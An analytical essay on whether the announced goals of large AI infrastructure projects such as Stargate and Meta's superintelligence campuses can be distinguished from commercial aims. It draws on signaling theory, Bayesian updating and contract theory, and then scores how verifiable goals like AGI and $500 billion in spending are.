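# The stated goals of large AI infrastructure projects, and whether they can be told apart from commercial aims

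## The projects and the goals their builders announce

Since the start of 2025, a handful of technology companies have been building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had capital expenditures of $413 billion in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, and Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Executives justify the construction by talking about machines more capable than any person, benefits to all of humanity, and keeping the United States ahead of other countries. The companies' shareholders and lenders expect a financial return. A company can want both, but it is hard for outsiders to tell which aim decides what the company does, and whether the larger goals are specific enough for anyone to tell if it has missed them.

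### What an AI data center is and what it costs

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and running the model means answering its users' requests. Both consume processing capacity, which the industry calls compute. Several such buildings on one site make a campus. (OpenAI would like the word to catch on: Hale (2026), in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*, reported the plan as an attempt to win people over.)

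The chips sit in racks a little over two meters tall. One standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 of them and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks the construction through satellite images and permits. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and rows of chillers outside the buildings release the heat into the air.

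Electricity is the main constraint on where these sites can go, so builders describe them in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. One gigawatt can power around a million American homes. A company may report only the power that reaches the computers (IT power) or the total for the facility, including cooling. The total is typically about 1.3 times the IT power, so a campus with 8 GW of IT power would draw over 10 GW.

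The cost estimates have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The figure is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compares estimates of about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. For Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, the chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn put the figure at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

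Chips also lose their value quickly. In a model of a typical 1 GW center, Epoch AI spread the cost of the facility and equipment over their useful lives, added running costs, and estimated a total of about $8.5 billion a year. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. So a center needs billions of dollars every year, from earnings or contributions, for as long as it runs.

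### Who builds, owns and rents them

The company whose name is on a project often owns little of it. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI expects to cost $32 billion, the developer Crusoe put up the buildings, the cloud company Oracle owns the computing hardware, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses it. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building another Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, and will operate it, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). SoftBank owns the chips there, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) puts the site's capital cost at $32.5 billion.

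The largest of these arrangements is in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had secured about 8 GW of IT power there. Building and equipping that much capacity would cost roughly $350 billion at Epoch AI's average cost per gigawatt. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia, whose chips will fill the campus, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the land, power and building work for the first 4.25 GW. OpenAI will start paying only when finished capacity becomes available, and expects to pay from revenue and money raised from investors.

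Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds for its own use but has begun to bring in partners, such as the asset manager BlackRock in a venture for its 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas. Firms called "neoclouds" own chips and sell computing time, mostly from buildings owned by others. The largest, CoreWeave, leases essentially all of its 49 data centers, according to *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter measuredai. The party that announces a grand mission is therefore often the tenant, while the landlord, the owner of the chips and the bank each have their own contracts.

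### What AGI and superintelligence mean

Most of the missions refer to one of two kinds of AI, and it is generally agreed that neither exists. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects the companies' own definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, prefers AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has described AGI as the point where AI can "match human performance at all tasks". These are three different standards. An AI could equal people at most cognitive tasks without outperforming them at most economically valuable work, and could do both while failing at some tasks that any adult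 can do. People also disagree about whether anyone could test for any of the three.

Superintelligence is a more distant goal. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, called it a vague term for AI that "vastly surpasses human capabilities in virtually all domains", including scientific creativity and social skill. One startup is called Safe Superintelligence.

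### Stargate, and four kinds of claim

On January 21, 2025, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle presented Stargate at the White House. The new company would build AI infrastructure for OpenAI. Its equity funders were those three companies and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's written statement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), is a few paragraphs long and contains all the kinds of claim that builders have made since.

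The announcement opens with the company's plan "to invest $500 billion over the next four years". This is an input target, a promise about what goes into a project, measured in dollars, gigawatts, chips or jobs. The partners then say the data centers will "secure American leadership in AI", provide several hundred thousand American jobs, and bring "massive economic benefit for the entire world". American leadership is a national purpose, as is protecting the security of America and its allies, which they add soon after. The jobs are another input target. The benefit to the world is a public benefit, meaning one that is supposed to reach people who own no part of the project. The partners name a technical end, the kind of AI they intend to bring about, only late in the announcement, where they look forward to developing AI, "and in particular AGI", for "the benefit of all of humanity".

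The goals that speakers gave at the White House differed somewhat from the document's and from one another's. Gerut (2025) reported in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* that Trump gave a figure of 100,000 jobs. Larry Ellison of Oracle talked about early detection of cancer and a vaccine against it. Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank and became Stargate's chairman, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" but "that's not the goal". After AGI, he said, "artificial super intelligence will come to solve the issues" that people had never imagined solving. The two lead partners therefore had different technical goals on the first day, AGI in the written statement and superintelligence in Son's remarks.

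OpenAI has since changed how it describes the commitment. By September 2025 OpenAI (2025) was calling it a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment", which works out at $50 billion per gigawatt, toward the upper end of the cost estimates. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) said that at the launch "we committed to securing 10GW" in the United States by 2029, and declared the milestone passed. The launch statement, however, has no figure in gigawatts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes clear that "securing" meant signing contracts, so the milestone doesn't measure how much capacity is running. Bloomberg also noted that Stargate, at first a venture of three companies, had become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans.

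The same April text describes Stargate's purpose as building what is needed "to bring the benefits of AI to everyone". The national purpose is less prominent than in 2025; the text says that the "countries and companies" that can build compute at scale will help shape AI's future. SB Energy's co-chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, stated a national purpose more directly in OpenAI's announcement of the companies' partnership, linking the campuses to America's place in AI. For Pike County, OpenAI cited 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones, thanked the Trump administration, and repeated its mission "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". It also wrote that it expects to use the capacity to "maintain our lead as the frontier AI research laboratory", which is in a sense a technical goal, but one about its position relative to other laboratories.

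### Meta's personal superintelligence

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the company's goal in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on July 30, 2025. Its phrase "personal superintelligence that empowers everyone" combines the technical goal with the public benefit. In a video released with the initiative, Zuckerberg described an AI that helps its owner "achieve your goals" and "be a better friend". In a later letter of about 6,500 words, quoted by PPC Land, he wrote that other laboratories mostly build AI for companies and governments, and that if they lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals".

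Meta's campuses for this goal include Prometheus, a 1 GW cluster, and Hyperion, a Louisiana site that can grow to 5 GW, The Stack reported. Meta plans to finish Hyperion's first 2 GW by 2030. In January 2026, Zuckerberg created a unit named Meta Compute to secure the power for superintelligence. He announced that Meta would build "tens of gigawatts this decade", with "hundreds of gigawatts or more" to follow, as quoted by Fortune (2026) and Quartz.

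On a July 2026 investor call (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026), Zuckerberg called Meta the only major company whose primary goal is "putting superintelligence directly into people's hands". If Meta helps bring that about, he added, "we will continue to build a very strong business as well". Meta gave the most recent version of this goal in its third-quarter 2026 results (Meta, 2026), which describe the company as passing milestones "toward delivering personal superintelligence for everyone".

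### Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other large builders tend to state a mission for the whole company rather than for a particular site. Microsoft's is "humanist superintelligence", Suleyman's term for very advanced AI that stays under human control and serves people. Fletcher and Khan interpret Microsoft as treating AGI as a step toward a different goal. Microsoft's Fairwater campus was the most expensive in Epoch AI's November 2025 survey, with a forecast cost of more than $100 billion.

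Elon Musk's xAI says its purpose is to understand the universe. It has belonged to Musk's rocket company SpaceX since early 2026, and Musk presented the merger as a step toward carrying consciousness to the stars. xAI's construction target was speed, and it projected that it would bring its Colossus 2 site to 1 GW in 12 months.

Anthropic makes the Claude models and uses a campus that Amazon built in New Carlisle, Indiana. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh against shareholders' interests. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warns of the dangers; Goldman summarized his view as AI being perhaps the most important tool in history "if it doesn't destroy us first". When Anthropic announced $50 billion of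 American data centers in November 2025, it too gave job figures and appealed to American leadership. Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its head, Demis Hassabis, speaks mostly of science, or, in Goldman's paraphrase, of unlocking the secrets of the universe.

The table sorts this wording into the four kinds of claim. A dash means the statements above include no claim of that kind, though the company may well have made one elsewhere.

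| Project or company | Technical end | Public benefit | National purpose | Input target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate launch, January 2025 | AGI; for Son, superintelligence | Benefit of all humanity; cancer care | American leadership and security | $500 billion in four years; hundreds of thousands of jobs |
| Stargate, April 2026 | AGI, stronger models | AI's benefits for everyone | Countries that build compute shape AI | 10 GW secured by 2029 |
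| Pike County, August 2026 | Lead as the frontier laboratory | AGI that benefits all humanity | American industrial renewal | 8 GW of IT power; 35,000 construction jobs |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Power for individuals | — | Tens of gigawatts this decade |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | AI in people's service | — | — |
| xAI and SpaceX | AI for understanding the universe | Scientific knowledge | — | 1 GW in 12 months |
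| Anthropic | Advanced AI, responsibly developed | Humanity's long-term good | American leadership | $50 billion; jobs |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | Benefit to humanity; science | — | — |

All three OpenAI rows have entries in all four columns, and even a single sentence can combine several goals. One from January 2025 cites national leadership, jobs and the world economy. Each column implies a different test of whether Stargate is succeeding.

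The builders also openly give commercial reasons in some of these texts. The January 2025 launch statement does not contain the words "profit", "revenue" or "return". But by April 2026 OpenAI was describing a "flywheel" in which more compute makes better models, better models attract more use, and more use improves "products and revenue", which pay for more infrastructure. In one sentence of the Pike County announcement, OpenAI gave both the needs of frontier training and "growing demand for our products" as reasons for contracting the capacity.

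## Whether a mission can be told apart from a profit motive

Imagine two companies that each announce a plan to build superintelligence and each start work on a campus of several gigawatts. The managers of one care about superintelligence and would accept a lower profit to get it. The managers of the other want to make their shareholders rich. An outsider will have trouble telling which is which, and the reason fits into a short argument:

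1. A company that wants to build superintelligence needs a great deal of capital, and revenue to pay for it.
2. A company that wants profit can attract capital and staff by announcing that it will build superintelligence.
3. Both companies therefore build the same data centers and say the same things, so neither the buildings nor the statements reveal the motive.

At today's prices, the need for capital is hard to dispute. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, which few donors could cover. But the need is fairly recent. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AGI, describes AI research until about five years earlier as mostly academic and driven by curiosity. Private investment overtook public investment around 2018 or 2019, and large companies turned the research into an engineering and product business.

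The premise also assumes that the company has to build superintelligence itself, and that more compute is the way to do it. A company that only wanted AGI to benefit humanity, whoever made it, could spend its money on safety research or lobbying for regulation without owning a campus. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, doubts that today's chips and models are the right technology for reproducing what a brain does. So the premise holds for companies that believe they must build superintelligence themselves with present methods, as most of the builders do.

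There is less evidence that announcing superintelligence as a goal brings in money and staff. Aguirre describes a loop in which success attracts investment, talent and competition, which lead to more success. But this is success with working systems and products, which might attract the same investors even if the company had a less ambitious mission. Donovan, a former White House science official, suggests why a grand promise could still help. Promoters of superintelligence, like promoters of fusion energy, offer assurances that "utopia is just one round of investment away". Fusion has a recognizable endpoint, but nobody knows how to measure superintelligence, so investors may never be able to say that the promise was broken. Even if the announcement brings in little, a profit-seeking company will make it as long as it earns more than it costs.

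The conclusion goes a little too far, because the two companies will act alike only when mission and profit lead to the same decision. They might differ on how much compute to keep for research rather than sell to customers, or on whether to release a model that is both lucrative and dangerous. The argument does support the narrower conclusion that a campus and a mission statement are weak evidence of motive.

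### Profit given up as the measure of a mission

If a mission and a profit motive can be told apart only where they conflict, then a mission is distinct from a commercial aim to the extent that the company would give up expected profit for it. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from releasing a model now and $8 billion from releasing it after six months of safety work. If it waits for the sake of the mission, it is willing to give up at least $2 billion for it. The same company might refuse to wait if the delay cost $9 billion, so the distinction is a matter of degree.

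*Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) gives economists' standard definition of corporate social responsibility as sacrificing profits in the social interest. It adds that a firm makes such a sacrifice only when it voluntarily goes beyond its legal and contractual obligations. A builder that installs quieter chillers because its permit requires them therefore does not meet the definition.

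A company that loses money for five years in order to earn far more later has made an investment and has not sacrificed expected profit. Bénabou and Tirole list taking a longer view as one of three things people mean by corporate social responsibility. The second is doing good on behalf of customers, shareholders or other stakeholders who want it, which need not reduce the firm's profit if those people pay for it. Only the third, philanthropy that a firm's insiders choose for themselves, clearly comes out of profit. OpenAI's spending ahead of its revenue therefore doesn't sacrifice expected profit if its investors expect to get their money back with a return.

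A sacrifice can also serve an aim other than the announced one, such as prestige. Bénabou and Tirole report that anonymous gifts typically make up at most 1% of donations. They also describe a study of volunteer firefighters in Vermont that measured altruism by how much money each volunteer would share in an experimental game. The more altruistic volunteers differed from the others in their training, which few people see, but not in how they answered emergency calls, which many people see. By the same reasoning, a sacrifice that a company makes quietly is better evidence of a mission than one it publicizes, though outsiders are less likely to hear about it. Aguirre suspects another aim, power, meaning control over who gets superintelligence and how they use it. A company might give up a good deal of profit for that control.

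### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not in itself leave the sender better or worse off. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who sends such a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behavior, the sender in effect reveals only a range within which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, messages are more informative when the two sides' interests are more alike.

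An example in *Lecture 4*, slides for an MIT course (Wolitzky 2024), shows why. The truth is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and only the sender knows which. The receiver wants to pick an action equal to the truth, while the sender wants the action to be 3/16 higher than the truth. Suppose the receiver believes every report. A sender who sees 0 and reports it gets an action of 0, which is 3/16 lower than the sender wants. If the sender reports 1/4 instead, the action is only 1/16 too high. So the sender exaggerates, and a sensible receiver stops believing exact reports. A vaguer message, such as "one of the two lower numbers", can still be credible, depending on the probabilities of the four values.

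Wolitzky notes that if the sender always wants the receiver to say yes, whatever the truth is, then the receiver learns nothing from any message in any equilibrium, a result called "babbling". A company wants investors to invest, engineers to join and towns to grant permits, whether its managers care about humanity or about the share price. Both kinds of company would choose whatever mission statement works best, and an audience that understood this would learn nothing from it.

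Comparisons are a partial exception. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller cannot credibly praise both but can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A company that said which of its goals takes priority when they conflict might likewise reveal more than one that claims every goal at once, as OpenAI did at the launch of Stargate. The analogy is imperfect, since the seller is honest only because either sale pays the same, whereas a company cares whether its investors think profit comes first.

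A promise is also more credible when a company would face consequences for breaking it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, calls this "tying hands" in a 2023 brief on signals about AI, and gives public commitments to test models as an example. The consequences depend on other people being able to tell when the company has broken its promise, which is difficult if the promise is to benefit humanity.

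### Costly signals

Actions can persuade where words do not, but expense alone does not make an action persuasive. The action must also be harder for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) gives the example of employers who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. Poor workers produce 1 unit of value and good workers produce 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but it is harder for poor workers. An amount *y* of education requires *y* in money and effort from a poor worker, but only *y*/2 from a good one.

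Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A poor worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without studying, so poor workers don't study. A good worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so good workers do. The employers' belief that educated workers are better is therefore correct. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. But if education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and employers could not use a diploma to tell them apart.

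Building an AI campus does not by itself show whether a company is pursuing a mission or only profit. OpenAI's 8 GW campus in Pike County would cost roughly $350 billion to build and equip, but a company that wanted only profit would face the same bill and expect the same revenue to cover it. CSET uses the term "reducible costs" for signals that the sender pays for up front and can offset later, and a data center with paying customers fits this category well. An action can separate the two motives only if it is worse for a company that wants only profit than for one with a mission. Giving up revenue meets this condition, because a company that wants only profit gets nothing it values in return.

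### How far an observer should change their mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from data. An observer starts with even odds that a company puts its mission first (the mission hypothesis) or its profit first (the commercial hypothesis). The company then builds a campus. The observer thinks a mission-first company would do this with probability 0.9 and a profit-first company with probability 0.8. The revised probability of the mission hypothesis is

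(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%.

A project costing hundreds of billions of dollars has changed the observer's estimate by only three percentage points. Suppose instead that the company voluntarily delays a profitable model, which the observer would expect with probability 0.3 from a mission-first company and 0.05 from a profit-first one. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.15 / 0.175, or about 86%, that the company is mission-first. The delay is stronger evidence, even though it is unlikely under both hypotheses, because the ratio between the two probabilities is 6 for the delay and only 1.125 for the campus.

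| What the observer sees | Probability if mission comes first | Probability if profit comes first | Revised probability of the mission hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company builds a campus | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Company delays a profitable model | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% |
| Company has the chance to delay and does not | 0.7 | 0.95 | 42% |
| Company delays, but the delay is also good publicity | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% |

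More campuses would not help much, because a company that built the first one for profit would probably build the next nine for profit too. Ten campuses would bring the observer's probability of the mission hypothesis to 76% only if each were independent evidence. The result also depends on the starting probability, and an observer who began at 10% would reach only 40% after the delay.

The last row of the table describes a real dispute. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page document about Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at cyberattacks that Anthropic decided against a broad release. Anthropic gave access only to selected technology partners, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The podcaster Rob Wiblin called the decision costly and guessed that the model could have pushed Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against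 credulous AI hype*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Wiblin did not explain that figure, and that Anthropic may have been building excitement for an unfinished model before selling shares to the public. Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. A commenter on the forum post replied that businesses don't usually sell a product by warning that it may be extremely dangerous, or by volunteering errors that outsiders would have struggled to find.

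Everyone in this dispute agrees that Anthropic held the model back, but they disagree about how likely a purely commercial company would have been to do the same. If the chance is 5%, the observer ends up 86% confident that Anthropic is not purely commercial. If it is 20%, that confidence falls to 60%. Both the 5% and 20% estimates are hard to defend because outsiders don't know what the model would have earned or whether it was ready.

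Even a convincing sacrifice may be a poor guide to a company's later conduct. A delay in 2026, for example, is evidence about the company's managers at that time and what they could then gain, and both may change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes these two difficulties in discussing how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but they apply to companies as well. The first is "power shift". If AI brings enormous growth, sums that look large today may look trivial next to what a company could later gain by dropping its restraint, so a company that only wanted profit might behave well now and wait. The second is "type shift", when the people in charge leave or come to want different things.

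### Marketing, sincere belief, or two aims that coincide

With so little evidence from the buildings, people have come to quite different conclusions about what the missions mean.

Some regard the missions as mainly marketing. *Against credulous AI hype* makes this case about model releases, which it treats as advertising to customers and investors, because each release represents billions of dollars of spending and could bring in billions more. It accepts that advertising can still be true. The best argument for extending this view to the missions is that a goal nobody can measure commits the company to very little and may help it raise money. Donovan instead sees a political project that uses the urgency of superintelligence to get past the usual objections to its effects on energy, education and social programs. The unflattering disclosures that the forum commenter pointed to are harder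 to explain as marketing, although a company could also publish those to look trustworthy.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, also doubts that the grand goals drive the work. Hinton told Fortune that the companies' owners fund the research for short-term profits. The interview appears in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, March 2026), an earlier version of which Fortune ran in August 2025. Hinton added that researchers mostly follow their curiosity about the problem in front of them. If so, an ambitious technical goal is a good way to recruit them, so owners who want profit have a reason to announce one. The "short-term" part of Hinton's claim is doubtful, because owners seeking quick profits would have little reason to sign a 20-year lease on an unfinished campus, unless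 they expected the share price to rise long before the campus paid for itself.

In an April 2026 memo, *Our principles*, Altman defends the sincerity of OpenAI's mission. He admits that some of the company's behavior looks "weird", including "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and pushing for data centers around the world, and attributes all of it to a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity" (Altman, 2026). People who commit such sums to a technology probably do believe in it, since a cautious business would wait for the revenue. But they might believe that it will be profitable, and startups often spend ahead of their revenue for that reason.

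Reporters noticed how well the principles fitted the company's plans. In *Altman*, a short article for Sherwood News, Keegan suggested that the memo could be a defense of advertising in OpenAI's products, since ads can pay for giving AI to people without a subscription. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* makes a similar point about the compute purchases. The memo also says that the company may change the principles but will be transparent about when, how and why.

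Sincerity would not settle the matter, because people are poor judges of their own motives. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which each subject chose between $6 and $5. When subjects knew that taking the $6 would leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, about three-quarters took the smaller sum. In another version, subjects did not know what the stranger would get but could find out for free. Half chose not to find out and took the $6. An executive could likewise believe in universal prosperity but avoid asking whether a particular contract contributes to it.

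Aguirre offers a third explanation, in which the mission and the profit motive coincide. In this explanation, AGI is worth so much because it "can directly, one-for-one, replace workers", while lesser AI only makes them more productive. Aguirre argues that businesses will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace an employee, but not for a productivity tool. Labor accounts for a substantial share of the roughly $100 trillion world economy, so capturing even a fraction of that share would bring in trillions of dollars a year. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which emphasizes economically valuable work, comes close to describing a replacement for workers. A company could therefore pursue AGI for either reason without ever having to choose between them.

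This is the most persuasive of the three explanations for why the companies build, and Meta's chief executive has said something like it to investors. It fits the companies' stated missions less well. OpenAI promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity, but money that employers pay to an AI company instead of paying as wages benefits that company's owners first. Altman's memo leaves it partly to governments to work out how everyone else would share in that money, and says they "may need to consider new economic models". Building AGI serves both the mission and the profit motive, but the two can diverge over prices, access, safety and who gets the proceeds.

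### Partners with different aims

Stargate had four equity funders from the start, and they may not share the single motive that the argument so far has assumed. OpenAI might want AGI, SoftBank a return on its shares, Oracle a large customer, and MGX both a return and some influence for Abu Dhabi in a strategic industry. These are guesses, but members of a joint venture can want different things as long as they agree on what to build next.

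The question of what the venture would give up for its mission therefore has no single answer. If every partner has a veto, the venture can sacrifice only as much as its least willing partner will accept, unless the others compensate that partner. Contracts further limit what it can sacrifice. OpenAI could decide to hold back a profitable model, but it would still owe rent on any finished capacity in Pike County, and neither its landlord nor the landlord's lenders promised to give up anything for humanity's benefit. The definition by sacrifice still works if an observer applies it to each party separately and asks which party can make the decision in question.

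### Whether motive matters if rules can constrain conduct

One response is to rely on rules that work regardless of a company's motives. Bénabou and Tirole describe a traditional view among economists that firms should pursue profit while contracts, taxes and regulation protect everyone else. For example, a factory owner who pays a tax equal to the harm from each ton of pollution will pollute less, whether or not the owner cares about the environment. Aguirre takes a similar approach to AI, proposing legal caps on the computation that companies may use to train and run models, along with strict liability for the most dangerous systems. The caps would apply to every company, and Aguirre thinks even well-meaning ones need them because competition pushes all of them toward the same risks.

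Patell and Guest make a related distinction between showing good intentions and removing the option to act on bad ones. They call the second a "foreclosure guarantee", a step that makes the feared action very difficult or impossible. Such a guarantee would avoid the problems of power shift and type shift because it would not depend on what anyone later wanted. A hardware limit on what a data center's chips could do would come closer to this than any promise about their use, if engineers could make a limit that the owner could not remove.

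But the rules may be missing or weak. Bénabou and Tirole give several reasons why governments fail to correct markets, including capture by lobbies, the limited reach of national laws across borders, and poor information. All three are plausible for AI, where a few rich companies know much more about their models than any regulator does and can build in many countries.

Motive therefore matters most in decisions that no rule covers. A town that wants a builder to pay for a new substation can require it by contract, whatever the builder believes about superintelligence. But a law that requires a company to report dangerous abilities it finds in a model does not make managers look hard for them. The managers may have to decide how hard to look when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

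## What makes a goal verifiable, and whether AGI or superintelligence passes

Outsiders can hold a company to an announced goal without knowing what its managers wanted, as long as they can tell whether the company reached it. For example, on May 25, 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country, "before this decade is out", to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth". In a White House meeting that he secretly taped in November 1962, he told NASA's head, James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space", and explained that the point was to get to the Moon ahead of the Soviet Union. His motive didn't affect whether outsiders could check the landing.

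### Five conditions

A goal is verifiable if an outsider can determine whether the person or company that set it has met it. To make this possible, the goal has to state a result, how much of that result is enough, a deadline, a judge independent of whoever set the goal, and a consequence for missing it.

Kennedy's goal specified a result, landing a person on the Moon and returning him safely, rather than an effort such as spending money on rockets. One landing and safe return would meet it, but an orbit or a crash would not. The deadline was the end of 1969, or of 1970 if decades are counted from the year 1. Kennedy appointed no judge, but independent observers could check the result. The Jodrell Bank observatory in England tracked the lander's descent in July 1969, and the Soviet Union had strong reason to expose a fake but never did. The goal was weakest on consequences. Congress could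 have cut NASA's annual funding and the United States would have lost prestige, but Kennedy named no penalty for failure.

Each missing condition gives a company a way to avoid being held to its goal. If the goal has no threshold, the company can announce success whenever it likes, and if there is no date, it is never late. Without an independent judge, the company decides for itself whether it succeeded. If missing the goal has no consequence, it can admit failure and carry on as before.

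A goal can meet all five conditions and still not be worth having. A builder could promise to pour 10,000 tons of concrete by Friday, name an inspector and post a bond, even if nobody needed the concrete. Some goals are also vague for an honest reason. When OpenAI wrote its charter in 2018, nobody knew what AGI would look like, and a precise test chosen then might have measured the wrong thing. Hospitals also have missions that no outsider could declare complete. But people also judge hospitals by narrower goals, such as lowering infection rates to a set level by a set date. A company with a vague mission could publish similar goals.

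### What the parties can see and what a court can establish

Economists who study contracts use the word "verifiable" more strictly. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed much of the theory in papers from 1986 onward. In this theory, a fact is observable if both parties to a contract can see it. It is verifiable only if they can also prove it to an outsider who can enforce the contract, usually a court.

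Suppose a restaurant owner promises a cook a $10,000 bonus if the food is excellent. Even if both of them know the food is excellent, the owner can deny it and keep the money, because a judge who reads the contract a year later cannot taste the dinners. A sensible cook foresees this and ignores the promise. The owner could instead promise the bonus for serving 20,000 meals by December 31, which the till records would prove. But then the cook may hurry and make worse food.

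Grossman and Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), argued that when something happens that a contract does not cover, the owner of the assets involved decides what to do, which makes the right to decide valuable in itself. Hart and Moore, in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), studied parties who can both see how things have turned out but can't prove it in court. Such parties tend to renegotiate, and the terms they reach depend on what each could do if the talks failed.

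Some economists doubt that the gap between observable and verifiable matters so much. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that the parties could in principle agree on a procedure, with penalties for false reports, that leads both to reveal what they know, so that a court would only have to enforce the procedure. This works only if the parties themselves know whether the goal has been met, and AGI may not pass even that lower test. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* describes a joint podcast in which Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made clear that they shared neither a definition of AGI nor a timeline for it. Their companies had tied billions of dollars to the term, yet the two men might have looked at the same model and honestly disagreed about whether it was AGI.

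### Four announced goals

The table scores four goals from AI builders and the US government, with Kennedy's for comparison. "Partly" means the goal's wording excludes some outcomes but leaves the rest open to dispute.

| Goal | Result | Threshold | Date | Independent judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man on the Moon and back (Kennedy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| AGI that benefits all of humanity (OpenAI) | Partly | No | No | No | No |
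| Superintelligence for everyone (Meta) | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| $500 billion in four years (Stargate) | Spending only | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| American leadership in AI (Stargate, US government) | Partly | No | No | No | No |

The word "benefits" makes OpenAI's mission hard to verify, as does "AGI". On a strict reading, "benefits" means that every person ends up better off than they would have been without AGI. The goal would then fail if a single translator lost a job to AGI and found nothing as good. On a loose reading, OpenAI could meet the goal by offering everyone a free chatbot. The wording allows both readings, and the strict one also requires a comparison with a world without AGI, which nobody will be able to observe.

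Meta's goal of bringing personal superintelligence to everyone is partly measurable. If "everyone" means 90% of adults with an internet connection, for example, surveys could show when Meta reaches that share. But the result would mean little without a way to tell personal superintelligence from an ordinary assistant, and Meta's product names can't settle that because Meta chooses them.

Stargate's spending target is the closest to Kennedy's goal in form. The four-year period ends in January 2029, and auditors could then check whether the total had reached $500 billion, although the partners named no auditor. The auditors would first have to decide whether a signed contract counts as an investment, and whether money from a landlord or a chip owner counts as Stargate's. However, the target is for spending rather than for a result, as if Kennedy had pledged to spend $25 billion on rockets,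 roughly what the Apollo program cost.

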